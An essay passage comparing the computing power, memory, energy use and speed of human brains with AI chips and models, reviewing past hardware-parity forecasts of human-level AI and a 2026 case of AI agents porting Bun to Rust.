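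No chip sustains its peak for long, because it has to wait for data from its own memory and from other chips. Engineers call the share of the peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic "model FLOPs utilisation". According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection reached 21 percent of a 16-bit peak of 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s, or about 4.7×10^14 FLOP/s, while training its language model Beam on NVIDIA's GB300 chips. Slow periods after restarts brought the average down to 18 percent. In a later stage, with passages of 512,000 tokens, utilisation was only 7.7 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives more than 40 percent as the target for training.

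Using numbers with fewer bits raises a chip's peak speed much more than it speeds up real work. For NVIDIA's B200 chip, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists a peak of 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, twice that at 8 bits and four times that at 4 bits. But *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that 8-bit arithmetic speeds up the training of large mixture-of-experts models by only about 10 to 25 percent overall.

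The choice of peak also distorts the utilisation figure. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) follows a training job on 6,144 chips for 711 hours. Engineers looking for faults sometimes switched the job from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic to 16-bit only. Each chip did roughly the same work per second as before, but the reported utilisation rose because the software now divided that work by a lower peak. Utilisation can even exceed 100 percent when work done in 4-bit arithmetic is divided by a 16-bit peak.

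A reasonable rough estimate of a chip's actual speed is 20 to 40 percent of its dense peak for the format in use. A Rubin chip doing 16-bit arithmetic would then run at around 10^15 FLOP/s. That matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and is a tenth of the figure in the five-step argument.

### One running model

A chip's speed limits how fast a model can run, but the amount of arithmetic the model needs depends on its weights. For every token it reads or writes, a model performs about 2 FLOPs per weight in use, one multiplication and one addition. *DAiSy* (2026) uses the same convention, counting 2nab FLOPs to multiply an n×a matrix by an a×b matrix. Here n is the number of tokens and ab is the number of weights.

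Only the weights used for a token count toward its operations. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many alternative blocks and use only a few for each token. One example is Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reported 1.05 trillion weights for the preview version in October, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. For the finished model, Mistral (2026) gives 52 billion active weights. With either figure, the model needs about 10^11 FLOPs per token. Counting all 1.05 trillion weights would give 2×10^12, about twenty times too many.

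At 100 tokens per second, Large 4 therefore uses about 10^13 FLOP/s. That is a thousandth of 10^16, a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate, and equal to the bottom of his range. The speed is an assumption. A hundred tokens is about 75 words, and people speak at roughly 2.5 words per second, so a model writing at the pace of speech would need a thirtieth of the FLOP/s.

Counting operations per task avoids having to choose a speed. At 10^16 operations per second, a brain performs 3.6×10^19 operations in an hour, enough for Large 4 to process about 350 million tokens. If a task takes a person an hour and the model needs ten million tokens of trial and error, the model would still use 35 times fewer operations than the brain. But if the brain performs only 10^13 operations per second, the model would use nearly 30 times more.

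The rule of 2 FLOPs per weight leaves out attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Attention takes more operations as the text gets longer. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses a formula that includes it. For a model with 8 billion weights and passages of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 29 percent to the operations that the weights require. At a million tokens, by the same formula, attention would take 35 times as many operations as the weights, unless the designers used a kind that needs fewer. In Beam's main training, attention accounted for only about 2 percent of the total, because the software kept tokens from drawing on unrelated documents. The simple rule is good enough for short texts but can greatly undercount the operations for very long ones.

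### One training run

During training, the computer also works out how each weight should change. This "backward pass" takes about twice as many operations as producing the prediction, so training takes about 6 FLOPs per active weight per token. The usual formula for the total is therefore 6ND, where N is the number of active weights and D is the number of training tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes the result as an estimate, not a measured total, and warns that published figures for different models cover different stages of training.

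Reflection trained Beam, which has 23.4 billion active weights, on 23.8 trillion tokens of text. The formula gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. This can be checked against the hardware. The company used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, which at their 16-bit peak would have performed 2.6×10^25 operations, eight times the formula's figure. Multiplying by the average utilisation of 18 percent gives 4.7×10^24, still about 40 percent above the formula's figure. The remaining difference probably comes from stoppages and lost work, since the 18 percent only covers time when training steps were running.

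Neither method counts Reflection's next stage of training for Beam, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This stage used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, more than twice the chip time of the first stage. Most of those chips were generating attempts rather than adjusting weights, so applying 6ND to the original text gives a poor estimate of the total operations.

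A brain running at 10^16 operations per second performs about 10^25 operations in thirty years, and one running at 10^15 performs about 10^24. Beam's first stage falls between the two. Other companies have used far more computation for training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, has estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is 50 times the higher brain total and 500 times the lower one. Even a brain running at 10^17 operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, would perform only a fifth as many operations by age thirty.

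### Why the two comparisons point in opposite directions

By these figures, a running model uses a thousandth as many operations as the brain, while a large training run uses fifty times as many as a brain does in thirty years. Both can be true because developers use far more computation to train a model than they use each time they run it.

Training takes 6ND operations and running takes 2N per token, so training takes as many operations as processing 3D tokens with the finished model. For Beam, this is about 71 trillion tokens. One copy writing 100 tokens per second would need more than 22,000 years to produce them. A brain learns while it works, so the operations it performs over thirty years count as both learning and use.

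Models also learn from far more text than people do. Someone who listened to speech for sixteen hours a day for thirty years, at 150 words per minute, would hear about 1.6 billion words, or some 2 billion tokens. Beam's training text was more than 10,000 times as long.

Comparing the computation an AI system uses while running with the brain's helps estimate how many copies a given amount of hardware could support and what they would cost. If a system as capable as a person needed only 10^13 FLOP/s, the hardware that trained it could run a very large number of copies. Comparing the computation used in training helps estimate what it takes to create a system, but not what a copy costs to run.

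Neither comparison measures ability. A model may use few operations because its software is efficient, or because it does less than a brain, which also controls a body and keeps learning. The lifetime total has its own gap, since a baby's brain already has a structure that evolution produced over hundreds of millions of years. (A count of one training run likewise leaves out the experiments that led up to it.)

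### Memory, data movement and energy

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom considered one byte a reasonable guess for what a synapse stores. At that size, a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would hold 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so matching the brain's memory would take about 350 to 3,500 chips, even though three chips together have a 16-bit peak above 10^16 FLOP/s.

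Bostrom expected speed to be a harder requirement to meet than memory. Computers had historically had about one byte of memory for every operation per second, and he assumed this ratio would roughly hold. A Rubin chip has one byte of memory for every 14,000 16-bit operations per second.

Current models need much less memory than these brain figures suggest. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives the compressed model's size as about 610 gigabytes, which fits on four accelerators of the previous generation. It isn't clear how to interpret the gap. A synapse both stores information and takes part in calculations, so a brain may need many synapses to use one fact in many places, whereas a computer can store the fact once and fetch it repeatedly. The model may also need less memory because it contains less knowledge and can do less than a brain.

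The speed of a chip's memory also limits how fast a model can write. To write a token for a single user, the chip must read every active weight from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights on an older chip, the A100. The weights take up 140 gigabytes and the memory delivers 2,000 gigabytes per second, so the model can write at most about 14 tokens per second. That uses 2×10^12 FLOP/s, less than 1 percent of the chip's peak. Companies make fuller use of the chip by serving many users at once, so that it uses each weight several times per read.

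A brain hardly has this problem, because the strength of a synapse is stored at the synapse that uses it. If a computer had to fetch one byte for each synaptic event, it would need to move 18 to 640 terabytes per second, based on AI Impacts' range of 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 events per second. One Rubin chip moves 19.2 terabytes per second.

| Measure | Brain | One Rubin chip | Chips needed to match a brain |
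|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 16-bit peak | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 4×10^15 FLOP/s | 0.0025 to 25 |
| Memory, at one byte per synapse | 100 to 1,000 TB | 0.288 TB | 350 to 3,500 |
| Data movement, at one byte per event | 18 to 640 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 1 to 33 |

Whether the brain or the chip uses energy more efficiently depends on the estimate of the brain's operations per second, as it did in Sharma's comparison. NVIDIA expects a 100-megawatt data centre to hold 40,000 Rubin chips, which comes to 2,500 watts for each chip and its share of the other equipment. At peak, each chip would perform 1.6×10^12 operations per joule with 16-bit numbers and 7×10^12 with 8-bit numbers. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts performs 5×10^13 per joule, about 30 times the 16-bit figure and 7 times the 8-bit one. The chip would be ahead in both formats if the brain performed 10^13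 operations per second, while at 10^17 the brain would be ahead by a factor of about 3,000 with 16-bit numbers and 700 with 8-bit numbers. Real workloads fall well short of the chip's peak, so all of these comparisons overstate the chip's efficiency.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) were much more pessimistic in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They judged the hardware of the time to be about 100,000 times less energy-efficient than brains, one of their reasons for thinking AI is unlikely to do most human work cheaply by 2043. But they assumed that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 100,000 to a million times Carlsmith's central estimate. With his figure, the efficiency gap would disappear. They were also unsure how much computation AI would need, and put only an 80 percent chance on it being within a factor of 10,000 of their brain figure in either direction.

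Comparing the energy used for a piece of work doesn't require an estimate of the brain's operations. A person speaking at 150 words per minute produces about 3.3 tokens per second, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per token. Large 4's 10^11 operations per token would take about 0.65 joules on a Rubin system running at a tenth of its 16-bit peak. On these assumptions the model uses less energy per word, unless it writes more than about nine tokens of preliminary reasoning for each token of its answer, as many models do on hard problems. The brain also does other things during speech, so this comparison works only for producing text.

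### Forecasts that relied on hardware parity

Several well-known forecasts estimated when computers would match the brain's operations per second and treated this as a rough date for human-level AI. Moravec, one of the first to make such forecasts, recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) how these forecasts had changed. In the early 1970s, he compared switching operations in the brain and in computers, and concluded that a machine would need about 10^12 operations per second to match the brain. AI researchers' computers then managed 10^6. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in about ten years by connecting a million chips. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

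No such programme followed, so Moravec based his forecasts on the falling price of ordinary computers. By the mid-1980s he estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second, and he expected a $10,000 machine to match it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate to 10^14 and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030. The date barely changed, even though he now expected ten times the computing power for a tenth of the price, because prices had started to fall faster.

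Bostrom's dates were much earlier because they were for the best supercomputers rather than cheap machines. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024, and allowed up to another decade before AI researchers had access to such machines. His "wild guess" was that neuroscience might provide the necessary understanding of the brain by about 2012.

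In his 2005 book, Kurzweil forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that its conversation would be indistinguishable from a person's. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he accepted that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", but expected brain scanning and modelling to improve exponentially and supply the software in time. As AI Impacts points out, he never measured this progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so his argument doesn't show that the software would arrive by the same date.

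The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. In 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6×10^14 operations per second, above Moravec's estimate for the brain. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018, also within Bostrom's window. Desktop machines can now exceed Moravec's 10^14 too. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* lists a workstation card with a 16-bit peak of 5×10^14, although it costs far more than $1,000.

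Human-level AI did not arrive when Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure. Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent. He and Kurzweil had expected the software to come from a detailed understanding of the brain, but the software that eventually worked didn't require one. Developers train it with backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's weights. Bostrom had dismissed this method as unsuited to networks of more than a few thousand neurons, but it is now used to train models with a trillion weights.

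The running and training counts help explain the delay. In 2004, according to Moravec, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. Judged only by its arithmetic speed, that cluster could have run Large 4 at 100 tokens per second. But nobody had the weights, and producing them would have taken far too long. The first stage of Beam's training would have taken the cluster over 10,000 years and Blue Gene/L about 400. The early forecasters estimated when a computer could run a human-level program, but creating one by today's methods takes vastly more computation than running it.

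Software and hardware aren't independent. McCarthy was right that ideas were missing, but those ideas only became useful once researchers had enough computing power to train large networks. A better method might still have produced capable AI on older machines, since people learn from far less text than these networks do.

### Cotra's training requirements

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a draft report forecasting "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She based the forecast on an estimate of the compute needed to train such a system, rather than on the date when hardware would match the brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls hers the most mechanistically rigorous approach to forecasting human-level AI.

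Cotra used several biological "anchors". The lowest was the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s over 10^9 seconds gives 10^24 FLOP, which she adjusted upwards because early artificial designs would probably be less efficient than brains. The highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most weight to methods in between, in which she assumed that a transformative model would run at roughly 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the brain estimate, and used trends in machine learning to estimate how many training examples a network of that size would need. The total then depended on how long the model had to act before its performance could be judged. Training with an hour of activity per example would take 3,600 times as much computation as training with a second per example.

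Cotra combined these training requirements with forecasts of cheaper computing, better algorithms and greater spending. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, with a 15 percent chance of it by 2036. Tom Davidson used her training requirements in a 2023 model that added growing investment in research, and got a median of 2043. By then, Cotra had moved her median to about 2040.

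Her approach fixed the main error of the earlier forecasts, but it still relied on estimates of the brain's computation. Critics, including Yudkowsky, objected that these may have little bearing on how much computation an artificial system needs, and that a breakthrough in algorithms could make the forecasts obsolete. In 2023, Epoch AI proposed a "Direct Approach" that uses the measured relationship between training compute and a network's prediction errors, instead of biological estimates, to set an upper bound on the compute that transformative AI would require.

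Training runs have since far exceeded the unadjusted lifetime anchor. If the estimate for Grok 4 is right, xAI used 500 times as many operations to train it, and no change comparable to the industrial revolution immediately followed. With the methods of 2025, the number of operations a brain performs in a lifetime was therefore not enough to produce such a change, though this is little evidence about the higher anchors. The gap between 10^24 and 10^41 is so large that the choice of anchor matters much more than a tenfold error in the brain estimate.

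## Checking which limits of the human brain are fixed

The second premise of the five-step argument is that people can't enlarge or redesign their brains. This is largely true of an individual adult, but the limits on size, speed and learning have different causes, and people have found ways around some of them.

### Volume, power and neurons

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. The bones of an adult skull have joined together, so the brain has no room to grow. Birth limits brain size earlier in life, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Most human brain growth happens after birth, which partly avoids this limit.

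According to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*, the brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that the energy used per neuron varied by only 40 percent. A brain with twice as many neurons would therefore need roughly twice the power.

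Doubling the neurons in a human brain, which runs on 20 watts, would take about 410 more kilocalories a day. A wild ape would struggle to eat that much more. A gorilla has about a third as many neurons as a person and already spends some eight hours a day eating. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy kept the brains of other great apes from gaining more neurons, and that human ancestors overcame it, perhaps by cooking, which makes food easier to digest. For most people today, 410 kilocalories is a small meal, so food no longer explains why the brain stays at 20 watts. The brain grows according to a genetic plan, which eating more doesn't change.

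The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than textbooks suggest. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the usual figure of 86 billion to a study of four men's brains, which supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. The only other study he found, of five elderly women, gives an average of 61 to 73 billion. Among those women, the lightest brain (1,014 grams) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63 billion. These differences hardly affect estimates of the brain's operations per second, which vary by factors of thousands, but they show that volume is a crude measure of how many neurons a brain contains.

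### What a larger brain is worth

The skull's fixed size matters mainly if brain size affects ability, and among people it seems to have a small effect. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. About 6 percent of the variation in IQ (0.24 squared) therefore goes along with variation in brain volume. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score 3.6 IQ points higher on average.

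The correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on how the studies were selected and analysed, and selective reporting probably inflated the result somewhat. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a similar figure, 0.276, from one sample of 18,426 people in Britain. It also notes that men and women differ substantially in brain size but little or not at all in average intelligence, so other features of the brain must be able to compensate for smaller volume. A correlation can't show what would happen if someone enlarged a brain, and these studies cover a narrow range of sizes, since hardly anyone has a brain twice the average size.

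In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), Herculano-Houzel described the human brain as an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale. It has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, and the mass expected of a primate brain with that many. If she is right, a large increase in the number of neurons, without a radically new design, contributed to a very large increase in ability.

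The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had 6 billion, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion.

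The evidence on cognitive ability is also weaker than the evidence on neuron counts. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* says that the data comparing primates' cognitive abilities are neither accurate nor comprehensive, and that body size appears to predict those abilities better than brain size. Humans also have language and thousands of years of accumulated culture. The comparison with apes makes it plausible that more hardware would help a mind, but it can't show how much a given increase would help an AI system built on different principles.

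### Signal speed and the size of a brain

In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom also compared signal speeds in brains and computers. Nerve impulses travel at 120 metres per second at most. Light, which can carry signals between processors, travels at 300 million metres per second, 2.5 million times faster.

Slow signals limit how large a brain can be while its parts still work closely together. Suppose any two parts must exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. A signal then has 5 milliseconds each way, enough to cover 60 centimetres at 120 metres per second. A sphere of that diameter has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, about 80 times that of a human brain. For an electronic system, Bostrom calculated a maximum of 6.1×10^17 cubic metres, a sphere about 1,000 kilometres across.

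Delay could limit the brain's growth much sooner than this suggests, because only the thickest and best-insulated nerve fibres reach 120 metres per second, and many fibres inside the brain are much slower. At 10 metres per second, the same reply time allows a sphere only 5 centimetres across, which is smaller than a human brain. A larger brain would have to rely more on groups of neurons that work separately. According to *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, as animals' brains get bigger, neurons in different parts move further apart, and the brain may divide into more distinct modules. A brain with twice as many neurons might therefore be less than twice as capable on a problem that needs all of them.

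Low firing rates also limit what a single brain can do quickly. Bostrom estimates that anything it does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain makes up for this by doing many things at once, which works well for recognising a face but badly for long division.

### The 10,000-fold speed advantage

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, turns the firing-rate comparison into an estimate of thinking speed:

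1. A transistor can switch at least 10^9 times per second.
2. A neuron fires at most about 100 times per second.
3. Suppose that reproducing one nerve impulse takes 1,000 transistor switches, each of which has to wait for the one before.
4. The hardware can then get through 10^6 impulses in a row per second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron.

Yudkowsky and Soares meant the allowance of 1,000 to be generous. They imagined an impulse whose strength changes repeatedly along its route, with each change depending on the last. They left out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, but said they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in series. Adding another thousand would halve the advantage to 5,000.

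The arithmetic is correct, and they offered it as a bound on what is physically possible, not as a prediction. However, it describes a machine that nobody has built, with separate circuits for every neuron, all working at the same time and already wired to think. The accelerators that run current AI systems reuse the same circuits for different parts of the network and have to fetch the weights from memory each time.

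A language model also has steps that must happen in order. Each layer of its network needs the output of the layer before, and the model normally has to finish one token before it can start the next. A model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens per second gets through 10,000 layers per second, so each layer takes a ten-thousandth of a second. A transistor could switch 100,000 times in that period, which is 100 times the allowance of 1,000. If one layer did as much work as one round of firing in the brain, which nobody has shown, the model would think 100 times faster than a brain, not 10,000 times.

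Comparing the speed of the output avoids this assumption. A hundred tokens per second is 30 times the pace of speech. But a model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer would deliver the answer less than three times as fast as a person could say it. Chips that keep the weights beside the arithmetic circuits can generate tokens faster, so present speeds are not an upper limit, though the figure of 10,000 is not a forecast either.

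### Ten bits per second

Firing rates are a poor measure of how fast a person gets things done. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) measured that speed in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They counted the outcomes a person could have produced or remembered in a task, converted that count to bits, and divided by the time taken. A Rubik's cube, for example, has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorising a scrambled one takes about 65 bits. One champion inspected a cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, which gives about 12 bits per second.

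| Task | Basis of the figure | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters per second at about 1 bit each | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 18 |
| Speaking | earlier study of 17 languages | 39 |
| Reading English | earlier research on eye movements | 28 to 45 |
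| Recognising objects | earlier study of half-second glimpses | 30 to 50 |

English text carries only about one bit per character because readers can usually guess the next letter. The figure of about 10 bits per second is rounded from a range of 5 to 50. The senses receive far more. Zheng and Meister estimated that the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of this before the person acts.

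The finding doesn't mean that the brain computes slowly. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, so the whole brain's internal traffic must be far greater. A language model also looks slow by this measure. A hundred tokens of English per second carry roughly 400 bits, but a model like Large 4 performs about 10^13 operations to produce them. Both systems do a huge amount of computation for each bit of output.

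Some comparisons mix up two kinds of rate. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) compares about 100 bits per second for human communication with about a billion for a computer. The human figure counts the information in language, whereas the computer's is the capacity of its connection, whatever passes through it.

The human figure also leaves out much of what bodies do. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, considered the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). The conscious rate is the relevant one for comparing humans and AI at research or planning. Zheng and Meister also concluded that machines will excel at every human task because their computing power doubles every two years. That doesn't follow, since faster hardware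 still needs software that can do the task.

The harder puzzle for Zheng and Meister is why people can follow only one line of thought at a time. The eye and ear process thousands of signals in parallel, yet even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Zheng and Meister discuss the idea that brains first evolved to steer an animal's movements. An animal can be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time, so it had no need to consider many plans at once. This remains a hypothesis, and nobody knows which circuits impose the limit.

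### Learning and copying

A narrow channel into the brain makes learning slow. Zheng and Meister calculated that someone who absorbed information at the limit day and night for a hundred years would take in about 3×10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. They assumed that nothing important reaches the brain by a faster, unconscious route. They defended this with the example of kittens that grew up seeing only vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted, but learning which angles were common took only about two bits. This regularity is very simple, so the example is less convincing for skills such as balancing or recognising a voice.

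Whatever the exact total, a skilled adult can't pass it on directly. An engineer can explain and demonstrate a skill, but the student has to rebuild it through practice. The compressed weights of Large 4 take up about 610 gigabytes, and a connection of one billion bits per second could copy them in about 80 minutes. The copy can do everything the original can if there is hardware to run it. The two figures in gigabytes don't establish whether the person or the model holds more knowledge, because a model may store the same knowledge less compactly than a person does.

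Bostrom noted that minds can exchange memories as files only if they represent those memories in the same format. Copies of one model can share new weights, but models with different designs generally can't, and may have to teach each other through text, as people do.

### A fast project in 2026

One well-documented project illustrates how these advantages combine. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner explained in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that about 50 automated workflows ran over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in that code. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust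 rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished a first draft in about two days, though none of it compiled.

Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the agents 33 times faster. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner had an interest in a good result because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. No human team did the same work for comparison. But the software does work. Willison (2026) found the names of its Rust files inside Claude Code, a program that Anthropic had already distributed to users.

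The individual agents weren't especially fast. Together they wrote 690 million tokens, or about 730 per second. If all 64 ran throughout, each averaged 11 tokens per second, a little over three times the pace of speech, and together they worked about 17,000 hours. Three engineers work about 5,400 hours in a year, and an average of only 20 active agents would have matched that total. Most of the gain in calendar time therefore came from working in parallel and around the clock rather than from faster thinking.

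Reading was different, because a model can process many tokens of existing text at once. The agents took in 5.9 billion tokens, not counting text the system had stored from earlier requests. A person reading 250 words per minute without a break would need more than thirty years to read that much, although the agents often reread the same code.

The task suited a large team of agents. They could translate most of the 1,448 files separately, and Bun already had tests with about a million checks, which exposed most mistakes. Sumner later listed 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Nobody had to decide what Bun should do, because the old version already did it. Extra agents would help less when each step depends on the result of the last.

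### People with tools

The Bun port is also evidence about people, because it shows what one engineer can do with AI. Even if the brain's design is fixed, learning changes its synapses throughout life, and a person can replace a poor method with a better one. Bostrom puts the capacity of working memory at only about four or five items, but someone with pen and paper can keep track of hundreds. Each person can follow only one line of thought at a time, but an organisation lets a hundred people follow a hundred.

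François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in the language, books, tools and institutions that earlier generations left behind. A person who grew up without them would achieve little with the same brain. In his view, no individual has ever designed something more intelligent than themselves, but civilisation has improved its own abilities for centuries. This has not caused an intelligence explosion, because new bottlenecks appear as old ones go. He expected an AI system to run into bottlenecks too, since it would depend on the same civilisation.

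One reply is that most of these tools still depend on a person to read and decide. A bigger library doesn't help anyone read faster than 45 bits per second. If computers did nine tenths of a project instantly and people took as long as before over the remaining tenth, the project would take a tenth as long. Better computers couldn't shorten it further without taking over some of the human part. AI systems can also read the books and use the tools that Chollet had in mind, so these don't benefit only people.

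Chollet was right that one brain is the wrong unit to measure, but his argument doesn't show that people with tools can keep up. The Bun port, for example, added about a million lines of code. At five seconds per line, Sumner would have needed 58 days without sleep to read them, so he relied on the tests, on agents that checked other agents, and on his own spot checks. When agents made mistakes, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. The tools let him work faster than he could read only because he handed most of the decisions to them.

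A fair comparison therefore gives people the same AI tools and asks which decisions they still make themselves. If people keep the important ones, their reading and thinking speed limits the whole system. If they hand those over too, the limits of the brain matter less, but there is also less difference between people with AI and AI working alone. (Experiments and other steps that fast thinking can't shorten delay both.)

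### Implants and genetic selection

Some people hope to remove the bottleneck by connecting brains directly to computers. Elon Musk has said that fingers are too slow for communicating with a computer, and that one purpose of his implant company, Neuralink, is to solve this. Zheng and Meister predict that with an implant he would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, because the limit is how fast he thinks. They cite blindfolded Rubik's cube solvers, who spend about as long inspecting the cube as turning it, so their hands don't seem to be the main limit on their speed.

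Existing brain-computer interfaces are slower than healthy hands and voices. One implant that Zheng and Meister cite decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decodes attempted speech at up to 62 words per minute. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second for the interface, against about 5 to 6 for a mouse. These rates can be very valuable to someone who can't speak or move but give a healthy person no advantage.

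Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past the speed limit on conscious thought. His caution is reasonable, since nobody understands the cause of the limit. But the evidence for the limit comes from people with unmodified brains. Nobody has built a device that adds memory or a second line of thought inside the brain, but such a device might get past the limit. A faster connection between the brain and the outside probably wouldn't.

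Genetic selection could in principle change the brain's design, but only in the next generation. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* estimates a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, so selecting for larger brains would be an inefficient way to raise intelligence. Selecting for genes linked to test scores would be more direct, but no faster. If parents began selecting embryos today, the children would start research careers around 2050, whereas chip makers release a new generation of accelerators every year or two.

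## Projecting how far an AI system's hardware can grow

The third step of the argument assumes that an AI system can run on more hardware whenever someone supplies it. Companies have so far supplied it quickly. Since 2024, the AI chips sold each quarter have had, on average, about 2.5 times the combined computing power of those sold a year earlier. Ten times the hardware doesn't make a system ten times as capable, so the value of this growth depends on how developers use the new chips.

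### What extra hardware buys

Developers can use extra chips to train a larger model, let a finished model work longer on a problem, or run more copies of it.

Larger training runs bring diminishing returns. A language model's error in predicting text falls roughly as a power of its training compute. With an exponent of 0.05, about the size that early studies found, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^-0.05, or 0.89. That is an 11 percent reduction, and the next 11 percent takes another tenfold increase. Even a small reduction can matter a great deal if it lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, but no scale gives "ten times as capable" a clear meaning. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 162 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's index of capabilities. Because the index has no natural zero, the ratio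 of these scores doesn't show how many times more capable Astra is.

Letting a model work longer helps most when something can check its answers. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one correct answer. If the chance is 0.1 percent per attempt, ten attempts have only a 1 percent chance. Without a check, the model has to guess which attempt is right. Extra chips do less for a single long attempt, because the model writes its tokens one after another. At 100 tokens per second, ten million tokens take 28 hours.

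Ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies of an AI system. The copies finish a project ten times sooner only if the work can be divided as cleanly as the translation of Bun was. They also share weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a thousand of them may be less useful than a thousand people who learned different things.

Companies also need hardware for experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and development and about half to serve around a billion users. In 2024, most of its research computing went into experiments, not final training runs. A company that gets ten times as many chips therefore won't necessarily make its largest training run ten times larger.

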